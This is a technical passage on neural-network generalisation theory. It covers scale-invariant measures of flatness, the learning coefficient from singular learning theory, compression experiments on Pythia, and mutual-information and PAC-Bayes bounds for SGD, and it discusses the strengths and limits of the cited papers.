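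ε-sharpness is the largest rise in loss inside a small ball around a minimum. Rescaling can increase it by shrinking one layer's weights until the ball contains the point where they are all zero. With a radius of 0.1, the largest rise around (1, 1) is 0.011. The ball around (0.1, 10) contains (0, 10), where the network outputs 0 and the loss is 0.5. Dinh and colleagues found no such construction for a version of ε-sharpness computed only over a random subspace.

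Volume fails in the opposite way, because it is infinite at every minimum. In the example, the weights with loss at most 0.005 fill the strip where w₁w₂ lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The part of the strip between w₁ = a and w₁ = 10a has area 0.2 log 10 = 0.46 for every a, and there are infinitely many such parts. If the layers differ in size, rescaling can make the volume of even a single box of good weights arbitrarily large. With 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs, the layers have 78,400 and 1,000 weights, and rescaling them with α = 1.01 multiplies the box's volume by about e⁷⁷⁰. Limiting the range of the weights, or using a prior whose total probability is one, makes the volume finite, but it then depends on the range or the prior.

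### Changing the coordinates

Dinh and colleagues also consider describing the same networks with different parameters. If w = g(v), the curvature at a minimum with respect to v is the curvature with respect to w times g′(v)². Suppose two minima, at w = 1 and w = 2, each have curvature 1 with respect to w. If v = w², their curvatures with respect to v are 1/4 and 1/16. The second minimum is then four times as flat as the first, although each network computes the same function as before.

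Practitioners routinely change coordinates. Weight normalisation, for example, writes a unit's incoming weights as a length s times a direction v/‖v‖. The length of v has no effect on the output, so doubling v divides every curvature with respect to v by four. Rescaling v can therefore make any minimum as flat or as sharp with respect to v as one likes.

The KL divergence does not have this problem. It averages log(q/p), and a change of coordinates multiplies the densities q and p by the same factor at each point, so the factor cancels. According to Dinh and colleagues, the problem arises because the original argument for flat minima relied on a KL divergence, which is invariant, while flatness is not. Replacing the divergence with a curvature keeps the posterior but drops the prior, which should change with the posterior when the coordinates change.

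For the same reason, the mutual information I(w;D) would not change if one applied the same rescaling to the result of every training run. Achille and colleagues' approximation to it would not change either, because the solution would move α times as far when the data change, while its Fisher information would fall by a factor of α².

### Which information formulas survive rescaling

The formulas derived earlier give different results for the two weight settings. The table uses β = 1 and, for the Gaussian case, a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

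| Quantity | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Trace of the Hessian | 2 | 100.01 |
| wᵢ²Hᵢᵢ for the two weights | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Information with log-normal noise (nats) | 0 | 0 |
| ‖w‖² times the trace | 4 | 10,002 |
| Trace bound on that information (nats) | 0 | 7.82 |
| Information with Gaussian prior and posterior (nats) | 1.22 | 51.82 |

Achille and Soatto's formula for log-normal noise depends on each weight only through wᵢ²Hᵢᵢ. Rescaling multiplies wᵢ² by α² and divides Hᵢᵢ by α², or the reverse, so the product stays the same. The noise and the log-uniform prior both rescale with the weights.

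The trace bound loses this property because it contains only the total squared length of the weights and the total curvature. In the example, it therefore multiplies the large weight by the large curvature, although that curvature belongs to a different weight. The bound rises by 7.82 nats while the quantity it bounds stays at zero. The rescaling objection therefore applies to the published trace bound, but not to the formula one line above it.

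Achille and Soatto drop the arbitrary constant from the penalty −½ Σ log αᵢ, but note that invariance under more general changes of coordinates requires keeping it. Suppose one stores v instead of w, where w = v³. The logarithm of v varies a third as much as the logarithm of w, so its variance αᵢ falls by a factor of nine and the penalty rises by log 3 per weight. The prior c/|w| becomes 3c/|v|, which lowers the constant by log 3 per weight. The sum of the penalty and the constant is therefore the same in both coordinates.

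A fixed Gaussian prior does much worse. Of the 51.82 nats at (10, 0.1), 50 come from the distance of the weights from the prior's centre and 1.81 from the curvature. Rescaling the prior as well, to a standard deviation of 10 for w₁ and 0.1 for w₂, brings the total at (10, 0.1) back to 1.22 but raises the total at (1, 1) to 51.82. No single Gaussian prior can give the same total at all equivalent settings, because there are infinitely many of them and the prior assigns little probability to the extreme ones.

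### The Fisher-weighted distance

Wang and colleagues estimate the information in the weights as N dᵀFd, where d is the trained weights minus the pretrained weights and F is the Fisher matrix per example. They say this estimate, unlike Hessian eigenvalues, does not depend on the network's parametrisation. The example supports this only under a condition.

With one example and squared loss, the estimate is the square of the dot product of d and the gradient of f. If the pretrained weights are (0.5, 0.5), the estimate is 1 for trained weights (1, 1) and 9.30 for trained weights (10, 0.1). Rescaling the pretrained weights as well, to (5, 0.05), brings the second estimate down to 1. Measuring d from the origin also makes the two estimates equal, at 4, because rescaling does not move the origin.

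The estimate is therefore exactly invariant under a linear change of coordinates that applies to the whole weight space, including the starting point. A nonlinear change preserves it only approximately, for small steps, because it changes the length of a finite step. For example, if a model predicts f = w and training moves w from 1 to 2, the estimate is 1, but with v = √w as the parameter it is 1.37. The estimate is also not invariant when two training runs share a starting point and end at different weights that compute the same function, which is the situation Dinh and colleagues describe.

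### Whether training reaches the rescaled minima

Dinh and colleagues prove that sharp equivalents exist, but not that ordinary training finds them. In the two-weight network, gradient descent with small steps changes w₁² and w₂² at the same rate, so their difference stays constant. To end at (10, 0.1), training would have to start with a difference of 99.99. A run that starts with weights of similar size ends near (1, 1). Weight decay also pushes the weights towards (1, 1), which has the smallest sum of squares among all pairs with product 1.

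Low curvature cannot by itself be the reason that a network generalises, because rescaling the weights can remove the low curvature without affecting generalisation. It could still be a useful sign of good generalisation among networks trained by the same procedure, but only experiments can settle that. Comparing networks with different architectures or normalisation is harder, because their weights may differ in scale for reasons unrelated to what they have learned.

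### Measuring curvature relative to the weights

One repair is to let the noise adapt to each weight. Give weight i a Gaussian posterior centred at wᵢ with variance s², and a Gaussian prior centred at zero with the same variance. The KL divergence is then wᵢ²/2s², so the weight contributes

½Hᵢᵢs² + βwᵢ²/2s²

to the objective. The best variance is s² = |wᵢ|√(β/Hᵢᵢ), and the contribution becomes √β |wᵢ|√Hᵢᵢ. Rescaling leaves this unchanged. In the example, with β = 1, the two weights together contribute 2 at both settings. The square of this sum, 4, is also the lowest value that rescaling can give to ‖w‖² times the trace, so the trace bound is at its best when the weights are balanced.

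Tuning a separate prior variance for each weight makes the prior depend on the trained weights, so a PAC-Bayes bound cannot use it directly. It also introduces as many free choices as the network has weights. The analyst can instead share variances among groups of weights and add a small term to the bound to account for choosing them. *Normalized Flat Minima* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2020) also uses PAC-Bayesian analysis to look for a scale-invariant definition of flatness.

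### Treating equivalent weights as one point

Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, treats all weight settings connected by a symmetry as a single point in a new space, called the quotient, and measures flatness as the trace of the Hessian in that space. In the two-weight example, the point is the product p = w₁w₂ and the loss is ½(p − 1)². The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are now the same point, so they have the same curvature.

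A trace still requires a way to measure distance in the quotient, and Miyagawa's definition allows any fixed choice. Measuring distance by changes in p gives a curvature of 1 in the example, whatever the target. Measuring it by changes in log p gives a curvature of p² at the minimum, which is 1 for a target of 1 and 9 for a target of 3. The quotient therefore gives the same trace for weights that compute the same function, but comparisons between different functions, which matter for generalisation, still depend on the choice of distance.

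For squared loss and an exact fit, Miyagawa proves a chain of results that leads from flatness to test error:

1. The quotient trace equals the average, over training examples, of the squared gradient of the output in the quotient.
2. This average limits how strongly the output responds to small changes in the input. The first layer multiplies the input by its weight matrix, so the gradient with respect to that matrix and the gradient with respect to the input contain the same factor.
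3. If most test inputs lie near training inputs, a network that responds weakly to small input changes makes small errors on them.

The final bound on the expected squared error is

2νr²(A · flatness + S²) + 4M²δ.

Here r is the radius of the neighbourhoods around the training inputs, δ is the share of test inputs outside all of them, and ν is at least 1 and grows when the test inputs cluster around a few training inputs. S limits how fast the true function can change, M limits the size of the outputs, and A depends on the first layer. The network must also be linear within each neighbourhood. For high-dimensional data such as photographs, few test inputs lie very close to a training input, so either r or δ is large, as Miyagawa acknowledges.

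The result also has a problem that Dinh and colleagues raised about input gradients. Whitening the inputs, or any other invertible preprocessing, changes how strongly the output responds to the preprocessed input, even though the predictions stay the same. Distances between inputs change too, so the bound depends on how the data are represented.

A further theorem says that if a step of SGD does not enlarge small displacements on average, the quotient trace is at most 2B/η, where B is the batch size and η the learning rate. For B = 128 and η = 0.1 the limit is 2,560. The theorem applies to SGD that moves in the quotient, but ordinary SGD moves in the raw weights. Gradient descent with η = 0.1 is stable at (1, 1), where the largest stable learning rate is 1, and unstable at (10, 0.1), where it is 0.02, even though these are the same point in the quotient and have the same stability limit there.

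Miyagawa checked the theorems on very small networks with one hidden layer, four inputs and 25 training examples. He tried 27 combinations of learning rate and batch size, and all 11 that met the stability condition respected the bound on the trace. He also trained 32 networks of different widths, and the 28 that fitted the data all had test errors below the bound. The test inputs for these networks came from within 0.15 of the training inputs, so the condition on neighbourhoods held by construction. In the run whose training curve he shows, the quotient trace rose as the training loss fell. These experiments confirm that the inequalities hold, but they do not test whether quotient flatness predicts which of two realistic networks generalises better. With cross-entropy loss, the first step of the chain fails.

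### Directions with no curvature

Rescaling also explains some of the zero eigenvalues. The loss is zero all along the curve w₁w₂ = 1, so the Hessian of the two-weight network has a zero eigenvalue at every minimum. At (1, 1) the eigenvalues are 2 and 0. Each hidden unit of a ReLU network adds a flat direction of this kind.

Having more weights than data adds many more flat directions. Each training image contributes at most nine independent directions to the Fisher matrix of a ten-class classifier, since the ten probabilities must add up to one. For a ResNet-18 trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, the Fisher matrix can therefore have at most 450,000 non-zero eigenvalues. The network has about 11 million weights, so at least 10.5 million directions have exactly zero Fisher curvature.

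When minima have flat directions, the Hessian H is singular, so its log-determinant cannot rank them and the Gaussian posterior with covariance βH⁻¹ does not exist. A prior of finite width fixes the formula of Achille and colleagues only if the loss stays flat along those directions across the prior's full width.

The loss function x²y² shows how the Gaussian formula can fail. The loss is zero along both axes, and all its second derivatives vanish at the origin, so the formula gives 0 nats for a minimum there, however many training examples there are. Yet the loss rises in every direction off the axes, and the weights must stay closer to one of the axes as the number of examples grows.

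### Counting volume instead of curvature

The remedy is to return to volume and measure how fast it shrinks as the tolerance ε falls. Let K(x, y) be the average loss per example above its minimum, and let both weights lie between −1 and 1, so the total area is 4. The code length for a solution with tolerance ε is log(4/V), where V is the area where K is at most ε. For x² + y², this region is a disc with area πε. For x², where y has no effect, it is a band with area 4√ε. For x²y², it is the set of points where |xy| is at most √ε. When |x| is below √ε, y can take any value, and otherwise |y| must be at most √ε/|x|. The total area is 4√ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)).

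| Tolerance ε | x² + y² (nats) | x² (nats) | x²y² (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.85 | 2.30 | 1.11 |
| 0.0001 | 9.45 | 4.61 | 2.88 |
| 0.000001 | 14.06 | 6.91 | 4.84 |

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models whose Fisher matrix can have zero eigenvalues, describes all such cases with one law. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

From here on, λ denotes the learning coefficient, not the width of a prior. The whole number m is the multiplicity, which exceeds 1 when flat sets cross in a way that adds volume, as the two axes do at the origin for x²y². The bowl x² + y² has λ = 1 and m = 1, the band x² has λ = ½ and m = 1, and the cross x²y² has λ = ½ and m = 2. Near a particular minimum, the exponent λ is called the local learning coefficient.

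With N training examples, differences in K much smaller than 1/N are undetectable, so the natural tolerance is about 1/N. The code length is then

λ log N − (m − 1) log log N,

plus a term that stays bounded as N grows. For x²y² and a million examples the formula gives 4.28 nats, against an exact value of 4.84.

When all d directions have positive curvature, the region is an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2 and the code length is ½ log N per weight. The Gaussian derivation gives the same rate for each well-determined direction. A direction with no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ, and a partly flat direction adds between 0 and ½. So 2λ acts as an effective number of weights, which need not be an integer.

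The learning coefficient also avoids the rescaling objection. Near a minimum, a smooth invertible change of coordinates multiplies small volumes by a factor between two positive constants, which changes c but not λ or m. Both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) have λ = ½ and m = 1.

The coefficient has this invariance because it ignores how large the curvatures are. The valley and the bowl of the earlier examples both have λ = 1, although the valley has ten times the area, a difference of 2.30 nats at every N. Whether this matters depends on the number of weights and the number of examples. Suppose a network has a million directions with positive curvature and 50,000 training examples. The leading term, λ log N, is then 5.4 million nats. Making every curvature four times as large adds 0.7 million nats to the bounded term without changing λ. The bounded term, which contains all of the flatness that the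 Hessian measures, is constant in N, but it can grow with the number of weights, and large networks have more weights than examples.

### A code with length set by the learning coefficient

Urdshals and colleagues turned the volume law into a theorem about a message in two parts, the model and then the data:

1. Sender and receiver agree on a finite list of distributions, such that every distribution the network can express lies within a KL divergence of ε from one on the list.
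2. Each listed distribution gets a code whose length depends on its volume in weight space. A distribution that many weight settings produce gets a short code.
3. The sender picks the entry closest to the best fit and uses it to code the N examples. The mismatch adds up to about Nε nats.
4. They set ε in proportion to 1/N. A coarser list would lengthen the coded data. A finer list would lengthen the description of the model without a matching saving, because chance variation in the sample already puts the best fit at a distance of about 1/N from the truth.

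The message is longer than the shortest code, which uses the true distribution of the data, by λ log N − (m − 1) log log N plus a bounded term. The theorem assumes that examples are independent, that there are finitely many possible outcomes, and that some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution exactly. It also assumes that the weights lie in a bounded region, that the model gives every outcome at least some fixed positive probability, and that the loss is an analytic function of the weights. ReLU networks do not strictly meet the last condition because ReLU has a kink at zero.

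Urdshals and colleagues call the independence assumption a severe weakness for language and suggest treating each stretch of text as long as the model's context window as one example. The theorem also compares code lengths for a fixed model as the data grow, so it does not guarantee that SGD finds the solution with the shortest code.

The total code length for a minimum of a neural network is N times its loss per example plus λ log N. Because λ can differ between minima, the minimum with the shortest code can change as N grows. This does not happen in models without redundant directions, where every minimum has the same λ. Suppose one minimum has a loss per example that is lower by 0.001 but a λ that is higher by 50. The minimum with the lower λ gives the shorter code up to about 670,000 examples, and the more accurate one does beyond that. Researchers in the field call such a switch a phase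 transition. It resembles the switch between guessing and applying a rule in the bottleneck objective as β changes.

### Estimating the coefficient

No one can compute the volume directly for a network with millions of weights, so Urdshals and colleagues estimate λ by sampling. They draw weights near the trained solution w\* with probability proportional to exp(−L(w)/β), times a factor that keeps them close to w\*. If the volume with excess loss below ε grows as ε^λ, the excess loss divided by β follows a gamma distribution whose mean is λ. The estimate is therefore

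(E[L(w)] − L(w\*))/β.

This gives ½ for a direction with high curvature, because noise at temperature β raises the loss by ½β there. A direction with no curvature adds nothing.

The samples come from a version of SGLD that adapts the step size to each weight. Urdshals and colleagues found sampling unstable at the temperature recommended in theory, so they used β = N/30 instead. The estimates depend on this setting, and they are in the hundreds for Pythia, a family of language models with millions to billions of weights. An estimate of 100 at β = N/30 means that the average loss at the sampled weights is 3.3 nats above the loss at w\*. Taken at face value, that is far too high for the samples to describe the region of nearly optimal weights. The method recovers known values for deep linear networks, but the true coefficient is unknown for large Transformers, and Urdshals and colleagues warn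 that their estimates probably differ from it.

They therefore use the estimates only to compare stages of one model's training, with the same settings throughout. Compression provides an independent check because it needs no sampling. If a solution occupies a large volume, rounding its weights coarsely should increase the loss only slightly.

### Rounding the weights of Pythia

Urdshals and colleagues took Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, saved at training steps between 2,000 and 90,000. They clipped each weight to a range and rounded it to one of a set of evenly spaced levels, choosing the range that did the least harm. For each saved model, they looked for the smallest number of levels that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. A model that needs more levels is harder to compress.

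The number of levels rose with the estimated coefficient, and the relation was close to linear over a large part of training, with R² of at least 0.98 for each model. The fits exclude some checkpoints at the ends of the range. Other loss tolerances gave curves of similar shape. The linear fits were worse when Urdshals and colleagues set the clipping range to the largest weight instead of choosing it.

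The agreement is weaker evidence than an R² of 0.98 suggests. Both quantities rise steadily during training, so either would correlate with anything else that rises steadily. Urdshals and colleagues report that the levels plotted against training steps look much like the levels plotted against the coefficient. A better test would compare models trained for the same length of time but with different coefficients.

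Their theory also predicts something different from what the experiment measures. For d weights it gives about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits per weight, so the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of levels, should grow linearly with λ. Their introduction describes the linear relation in bits, but their results section describes it in levels. The predicted number of bits is also far too small. With λ = 500, 14 million weights and ε = 0.5, the formula gives about 0.00004 bits per weight, whereas rounding each weight to one of just two values takes one bit.

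Part of the gap comes from the argument that connects volume to rounding. This argument requires only that a grid cell have no more volume than the region of good weights, so the cell may not fit inside that region. If K = x², so that the second weight y has no effect, the formula gives ¼ log₂(1/ε) bits per weight. Rounding both weights to the same precision takes ½ log₂(1/ε) bits each, because x needs that precision, though y does not. A code that uses bits only where the loss requires them could reach the lower figure. The theorem about codes does not depend on the volume argument.

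Other ways of damaging the models gave mixed results. When Urdshals and colleagues replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, models with a higher coefficient mostly tolerated less compression, but the relation levelled off late in training for the 6.9-billion-weight model. Removing attention heads at random produced curves too irregular to compare with the coefficient. Models with a higher coefficient tolerated less Gaussian noise, as expected, when the noise was proportional to each weight. The pattern was less regular when the noise had the same absolute size on every weight, which Urdshals and colleagues attributed to changes in the size of the weights during training.

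## Generalisation bounds that use information in the weights

A code length measures how much a network has stored, but it doesn't measure the generalisation gap, which is the average loss on new examples minus the average loss on training examples. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, bounded this gap using the mutual information I(w;D) between the weights and the training data. Adapting their bound to SGD introduced a dependence on the curvature of the loss.

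### From nats to a gap

For N independent training examples, the bound is

|expected gap| ≤ √(2R² I(w;D)/N).

R bounds how much a fixed network's loss varies from example to example. If the loss lies in an interval, R is at most half the interval's length, so R = ½ for classification error, which is 0 or 1 on each example.

The proof compares two ways of pairing weights with data:

1. Pair each trained weight vector with its own training set, or with an unrelated dataset of the same size. On an unrelated dataset, the expected loss is the test loss.
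2. I(w;D) is the KL divergence from the distribution of matched pairs to the distribution of unrelated pairs. By the inequality in McAllester's proof, the average of any function F over matched pairs is therefore at most I(w;D) plus the logarithm of the average of exp F over unrelated pairs.
3. Let F be t times the difference between a network's test loss and its average loss on the dataset. Over matched pairs, F averages t times the gap. Over unrelated pairs, the difference is an average of N independent errors, so the average of exp F is at most exp(t²R²/2N).
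4. So t × gap ≤ I(w;D) + t²R²/2N for every t. The best positive t gives the formula, and the best negative t gives the same limit on the other side.

For a loss between 0 and 1 and 50,000 examples, the bound gives these figures:

| Information in the weights (nats) | Nats per example | Largest possible expected gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 50,000 | 1 | 0.71 |
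| 115,000 | 2.30 | 1.07 |

The last row is a network that has memorised a random label from ten classes for every image. Its bound is vacuous because it is above 1, and the gap cannot exceed 1 for this loss. For the bound to guarantee a gap of at most 0.05, the weights can hold at most 250 nats, the information in about 109 such labels.

The guarantee covers only the average over training runs. A network that memorised everything in 1% of runs and learned nothing in the rest would hold 1,150 nats on average. Xu and Raginsky also prove a version that holds with high probability, but to keep the gap below 0.1 in 95% of runs, it requires the information to be below about 12 nats, compared with 1,000 for the average.

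Their bound also leads to the bottleneck objective and its exponential-form posterior. For a loss between 0 and 1, they cite an upper bound on this posterior's expected generalisation gap, which is 1/(2β) in the notation used here. At β = 10, the expected gap is at most 0.05 for any architecture, but a β this large may leave the training loss high.

*Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (Bu, Zou and Veeravalli, 2019) replaces the information the weights contain about the whole dataset with the information they contain about each example separately. For independent examples, these amounts add up to at most I(w;D), and they can be tiny even when I(w;D) is infinite. Suppose a model stores the exact average of 100 independent Gaussian numbers. I(w;D) is infinite because the average is a deterministic function of continuous data, but the average contains only about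 0.005 nats of information about any one number.

### A noisy copy of the training run

SGD has the same problem. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) notes that the mutual information tends to infinity when continuous weights are a deterministic function of continuous data, which makes the bound vacuous. Stored images have finitely many pixel values, so the mutual information is finite, but it can still be far too large for the bound to be useful. The noise in SGLD avoids the problem but worsens the fit to the training data.

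Neu, Dziugaite and colleagues (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, kept the noise but confined it to the proof:

1. Run ordinary SGD.
2. On paper, define a copy of the run that takes the same gradient steps, computed at the real weights, and adds Gaussian noise of variance σ² to every weight after each step. After T steps, the copy equals the trained weights plus noise of variance Tσ².
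3. Bound the information in the copy. If two datasets lead to steps that differ by a distance a, noise of variance σ² limits the KL divergence between the resulting positions to a²/2σ². The contributions add up over the steps.
4. Return to the real weights by adding a penalty, which is the rise in training loss caused by the noise minus the rise in test loss.

More noise hides more information but usually increases the penalty. Near a minimum, the penalty is approximately ½Tσ²(tr H_train − tr H_test), where H_train and H_test are the Hessians of the average training loss and the test loss. A flat minimum therefore permits more noise, which hides more of the data. The bound holds for every σ fixed in advance, so the analyst can pick the best one afterwards without retraining.

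The information part depends on how much each batch gradient differs from the gradient over the whole data distribution, and on how much that gradient changes when the weights change. *Learning Trajectories are Generalization Indicators* (2023) objects that these quantities are unavailable in practice. They are also hard to interpret once training reuses the same images, because the weights already depend on the batch.

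Neu and colleagues acknowledge that, for one pass through the data with small batches, their bound on the generalisation gap shrinks as N^(−1/3) only if the learning rate is proportional to 1/N. For 50,000 examples, that is about 0.00002, far below ordinary learning rates. They also note that their bound improves as batches grow, whereas in practice training with small batches often generalises better, and that their analysis does not explain why SGD finds solutions with a small bound.

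They also give a version that allows noise of any shape. If someone rescales the weights of every trained network in the same way, rescaling the noise to match leaves the bound unchanged. This version therefore answers the simplest form of Dinh and colleagues' objection, which the version with isotropic noise does not.

The shape of the noise in these bounds must still not depend on the run. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (Partohaghighi, 2026) relaxes this by letting the shape depend on earlier steps of training, as the step sizes of the Adam optimiser do. The proof compares the run with a reference process that cannot depend on the data. If the two use different noise, the bound grows by the KL divergence between the noise distributions. When the reference variance is twice the actual one, the increase is 0.097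 nats per weight at each step, or about a million nats per step for a ResNet-18. The extension is useful only if the reference can reproduce the adaptive noise almost exactly.

### A closed form with the trace of the Hessian

Wang and Mao (2021), in *On the Generalization of Models Trained with SGD*, removed the term for changes in the gradient, which grows throughout training because the copy's noise accumulates. What remains of the information part is the gradient dispersion V_t, the expected squared distance of the batch gradient at step t from an average gradient. They also assume that noise does not lower the test loss, so they can drop the test curvature. The bound is then at most

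(R/σ) √(η² Σ V_t/N) + ½Tσ² tr H,

where η is a constant learning rate and H is the Hessian of the average loss at the end of training. Choosing the best σ gives

gap ≤ (3/2) [ (R²η²T/N) · Σ V_t · tr H ]^(1/3).

Cutting the trace to an eighth halves the bound, but more steps or noisier gradients raise it. Suppose the number of passes through the data is fixed and the gradient dispersion V_t is inversely proportional to the batch size. Halving the batch size then doubles both the number of steps and V_t, so the bound doubles if the trace stays the same. The trace would have to fall eightfold to keep the bound unchanged. Doubling the learning rate raises the bound by 59% at a fixed trace, and a fourfold fall in the trace would offset this.

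Wang and Mao tested the formula with a one-hidden-layer network trained on MNIST and an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10. The estimated bound followed the true generalisation gap as they varied network width and the share of random labels. It fell as the networks grew wider, whereas bounds based on the number of weights rise.

The dispersion also tracked memorisation. With noisy labels, it fell at first, rose when the network began to fit the wrong labels, and fell again once it had fitted them. Wang and Mao used this to limit memorisation by shrinking any gradient that was longer than the one a fixed number of steps earlier. On MNIST with 20% of the training and test labels replaced at random, accuracy stayed near 80%. The best possible accuracy was 82%, because one in ten random labels is correct by chance.

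The curvature part suggested a regulariser that adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.03 to the weights and penalises the resulting average rise in loss. For a VGG16 image classifier, it raised test accuracy from 72.16% to 75.09% on CIFAR-100 and from 93.68% to 94.45% on CIFAR-10. Wang and Mao took the figures for the competing methods from another paper. The gains fit the theory, since the penalty is approximately proportional to the trace of the Hessian, but they do not show that the weights hold less information.

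### When the bound and the gap move in opposite directions

In *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether Wang and Mao's bound follows the generalisation gap when flatness changes. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates and batch sizes, using six networks at each setting, each trained on a separate sixth of the training data. As the batch size fell, the true gap shrank but the bound rose. The curvature part of the bound followed the gap to some extent, and the information part caused the mismatch. The formula gives this result if smaller batches reduce the trace too little to offset the extra steps and gradient noise.

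The experiments also cast doubt on the curvature part. The best noise variance for Wang and Mao's bound averaged about 0.000015 per step. Over roughly 10,000 steps, this gives every weight noise with a standard deviation of about 0.4, more than ten times the noise Wang and Mao used in their regulariser. A quadratic approximation is unlikely to hold that far from the minimum.

Peng and colleagues found a symptom of this when they restored the test curvature. Its trace was orders of magnitude larger than that of the training curvature, which made the penalty negative. Optimising the noise then drove the bound on the gap to minus infinity. They had to take absolute values to get usable figures, which loosened the bounds.

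### Shifting the weights along flat directions

Peng and colleagues identify two weaknesses in the earlier bounds. Isotropic noise is too strong in sharp directions and too weak in flat ones. Neu and colleagues allow noise of any shape, but it must have the same shape for every training run, even though each run ends at a minimum with its own flat directions.

To fix this, they shift the trained weights before adding the noise. The shift may depend on everything in the run, including the training data, so they call the resulting path an "omniscient trajectory". The weights averaged over all possible training runs contain no information about any particular dataset. Moving a trained network all the way to this average would remove all its information about the training data, but could change the loss a great deal. The shift is therefore large in flat directions and small in sharp ones.

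Leaving aside a correction for the gradient, the shift covers a fraction k/(k + h) of the distance to the average along a direction with curvature h, where k is a constant that the analyst controls. For k = 10:

| Curvature h | Share of the distance removed | Share left to reveal the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 1% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 9% | 91% |

The bound then has three parts. The first accounts for the information that remains after the shift, the second for the curvature at the shifted weights, and the third for how differently the shift changes the training and test losses.

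According to this analysis, generalisation depends on how the flat directions line up with the differences between training runs. The valley from the earlier examples has curvatures 100 and 0.01. Suppose the final weights of independent runs have variance 0.01 along the steep direction and 1 along the level one. Multiplying each variance by its curvature and adding gives 1.01. If the variances are swapped, the total is about 100. Peng and colleagues use "alignment" for the favourable case, in which the weights vary most where the loss hardly changes. The trace and the log-determinant are the same in both cases, so neither reflects alignment. Achille and colleagues had already combined curvature with the distance that the solution moves when the data change.

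In the experiments, the new bound tracked the true gap as batch size and learning rate varied, and it was only a few per cent larger than the gap. Unlike some earlier bounds, it also tracked the gap when Peng and colleagues increased weight decay. The information part fell from about 1 in Wang and Mao's bound to about 0.01 in a version of Neu and colleagues' general bound, and then to about 10⁻⁸. The first reduction comes from adding up the steps before squaring them. A step forward followed by an equal step back leaves no information about the data in the final weights, but Wang and Mao's sum counts both steps.

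One trend remained wrong, because the information part grew with the learning rate. This was probably because larger steps spread the final weights of different runs further apart, which outweighed the gain in flatness.

These results are weaker evidence about the role of information than the close agreement suggests. In the version of the bound that Peng and colleagues compare with the gap across batch sizes and learning rates, k is so large that the shift moves the weights almost exactly to the average. The average network does not depend on the training set, so its expected gap is zero. The third part of the bound therefore equals the gap of the trained network, up to approximation error. Peng and colleagues estimate that part from gradients on validation images, so the bound is tight largely because it measures the gap with held-out data.

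They acknowledge both problems, that the bound relies on population gradients and that its information part nearly disappears. They argue that the comparison with earlier bounds is fair because those bounds stayed much looser even when given the same validation data. This supports the new bound's accuracy, but it does not show that low information explains the small gap.

### PAC-Bayes bounds that need only training data

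PAC-Bayes bounds do not require population statistics, because the analyst can compute both the KL divergence and the average training loss directly. Neu and colleagues trace the idea of adding noise to the weights for such bounds to Hinton and van Camp in 1993 and to John Langford and Rich Caruana in 2002. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy adapted the idea to modern networks in 2017.

According to Peng and colleagues, Dziugaite and Roy obtained the first non-vacuous numerical generalisation bound for deep networks. María Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2021) tightened such bounds. Wenda Zhou and colleagues (2019) and Sanae Lotfi and colleagues (2022 and 2024) extended them to larger problems.

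For classification error, the high-probability version of McAllester's bound with λ = 1 limits the test error to twice the sum of the training error and (KL + log(1/δ))/N. With 50,000 examples, no training errors, a KL divergence of 1,000 nats and 95% confidence, the test error is at most 4%. The square-root formula gives 10% for the same number of nats, because it doesn't use the low training error. Requiring 95% confidence adds only 3 nats to the KL divergence in McAllester's bound. It loosens the high-probability version of the mutual-information bound far more, because that bound starts from an average over datasets.

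How flat a minimum must be for such a low KL divergence depends on the number of weights. For a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights, 1,000 nats is only 0.00009 nats per weight. In the earlier example, where every weight moves the same distance from its initial value and tolerates the same noise, the noise would have to be about 74 times as large as the movement, so training could hardly have mattered for a typical weight. An ordinary large network will not tolerate that much noise in every direction, so a useful bound needs a posterior or prior that concentrates the learned information in a small part of the weight space.

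### Learners that must memorise

Low information in the weights guarantees a small generalisation gap, but the gap can also be small when the information is high. The clearest evidence comes from problems much simpler than neural networks, where the loss is convex, its rate of change is bounded, and the weights are confined to a bounded region. Gradient descent solves these problems with an error that shrinks as 1/√N.

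Peng and colleagues summarise the negative results. Mahdi Haghifam and colleagues showed in 2023 that on some of these problems the standard information bounds for gradient descent stay above a fixed constant however large N becomes. These include PAC-Bayes bounds and bounds that add Gaussian noise to the weights. Idan Attias and colleagues proved in 2024 that for some of these problems every accurate learner must reveal a lot about its training data. Roi Livni published a related limit that year.

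Attias and colleagues measure this with conditional mutual information, which Thomas Steinke and Lydia Zakynthinou introduced to avoid infinite values. For each of N pairs of examples, a coin flip decides which one goes into the training set. The conditional mutual information is how much information the trained weights give about the flips when all the pairs are known. It is at most log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats per pair.

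Weights can reveal every flip and still generalise. For example, let each example be a random vector of length 1 with a million coordinates and mean zero, and let the loss be minus the dot product of the example with w, where w has length at most 1. With 10,000 examples, the w that minimises the training loss is their sum, rescaled to length 1. Its dot product with a training example is about 0.01, while its dot product with a new example is typically about 0.001 in size and equally likely to be positive or negative. Someone who sees w and a pair can therefore tell which member the learner used. With every flip revealed, the standard bound on the gap is 2.35, although the loss can only range from −1 to 1. The true gap is about 0.01, and it shrinks as 1/√N if the dimension grows fast enough to keep every flip visible.

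In this example, every w has the same expected loss, so a learner could ignore the data and do just as well. The theorem of Attias and colleagues is stronger because it concerns problems in which every accurate learner must reveal its data.

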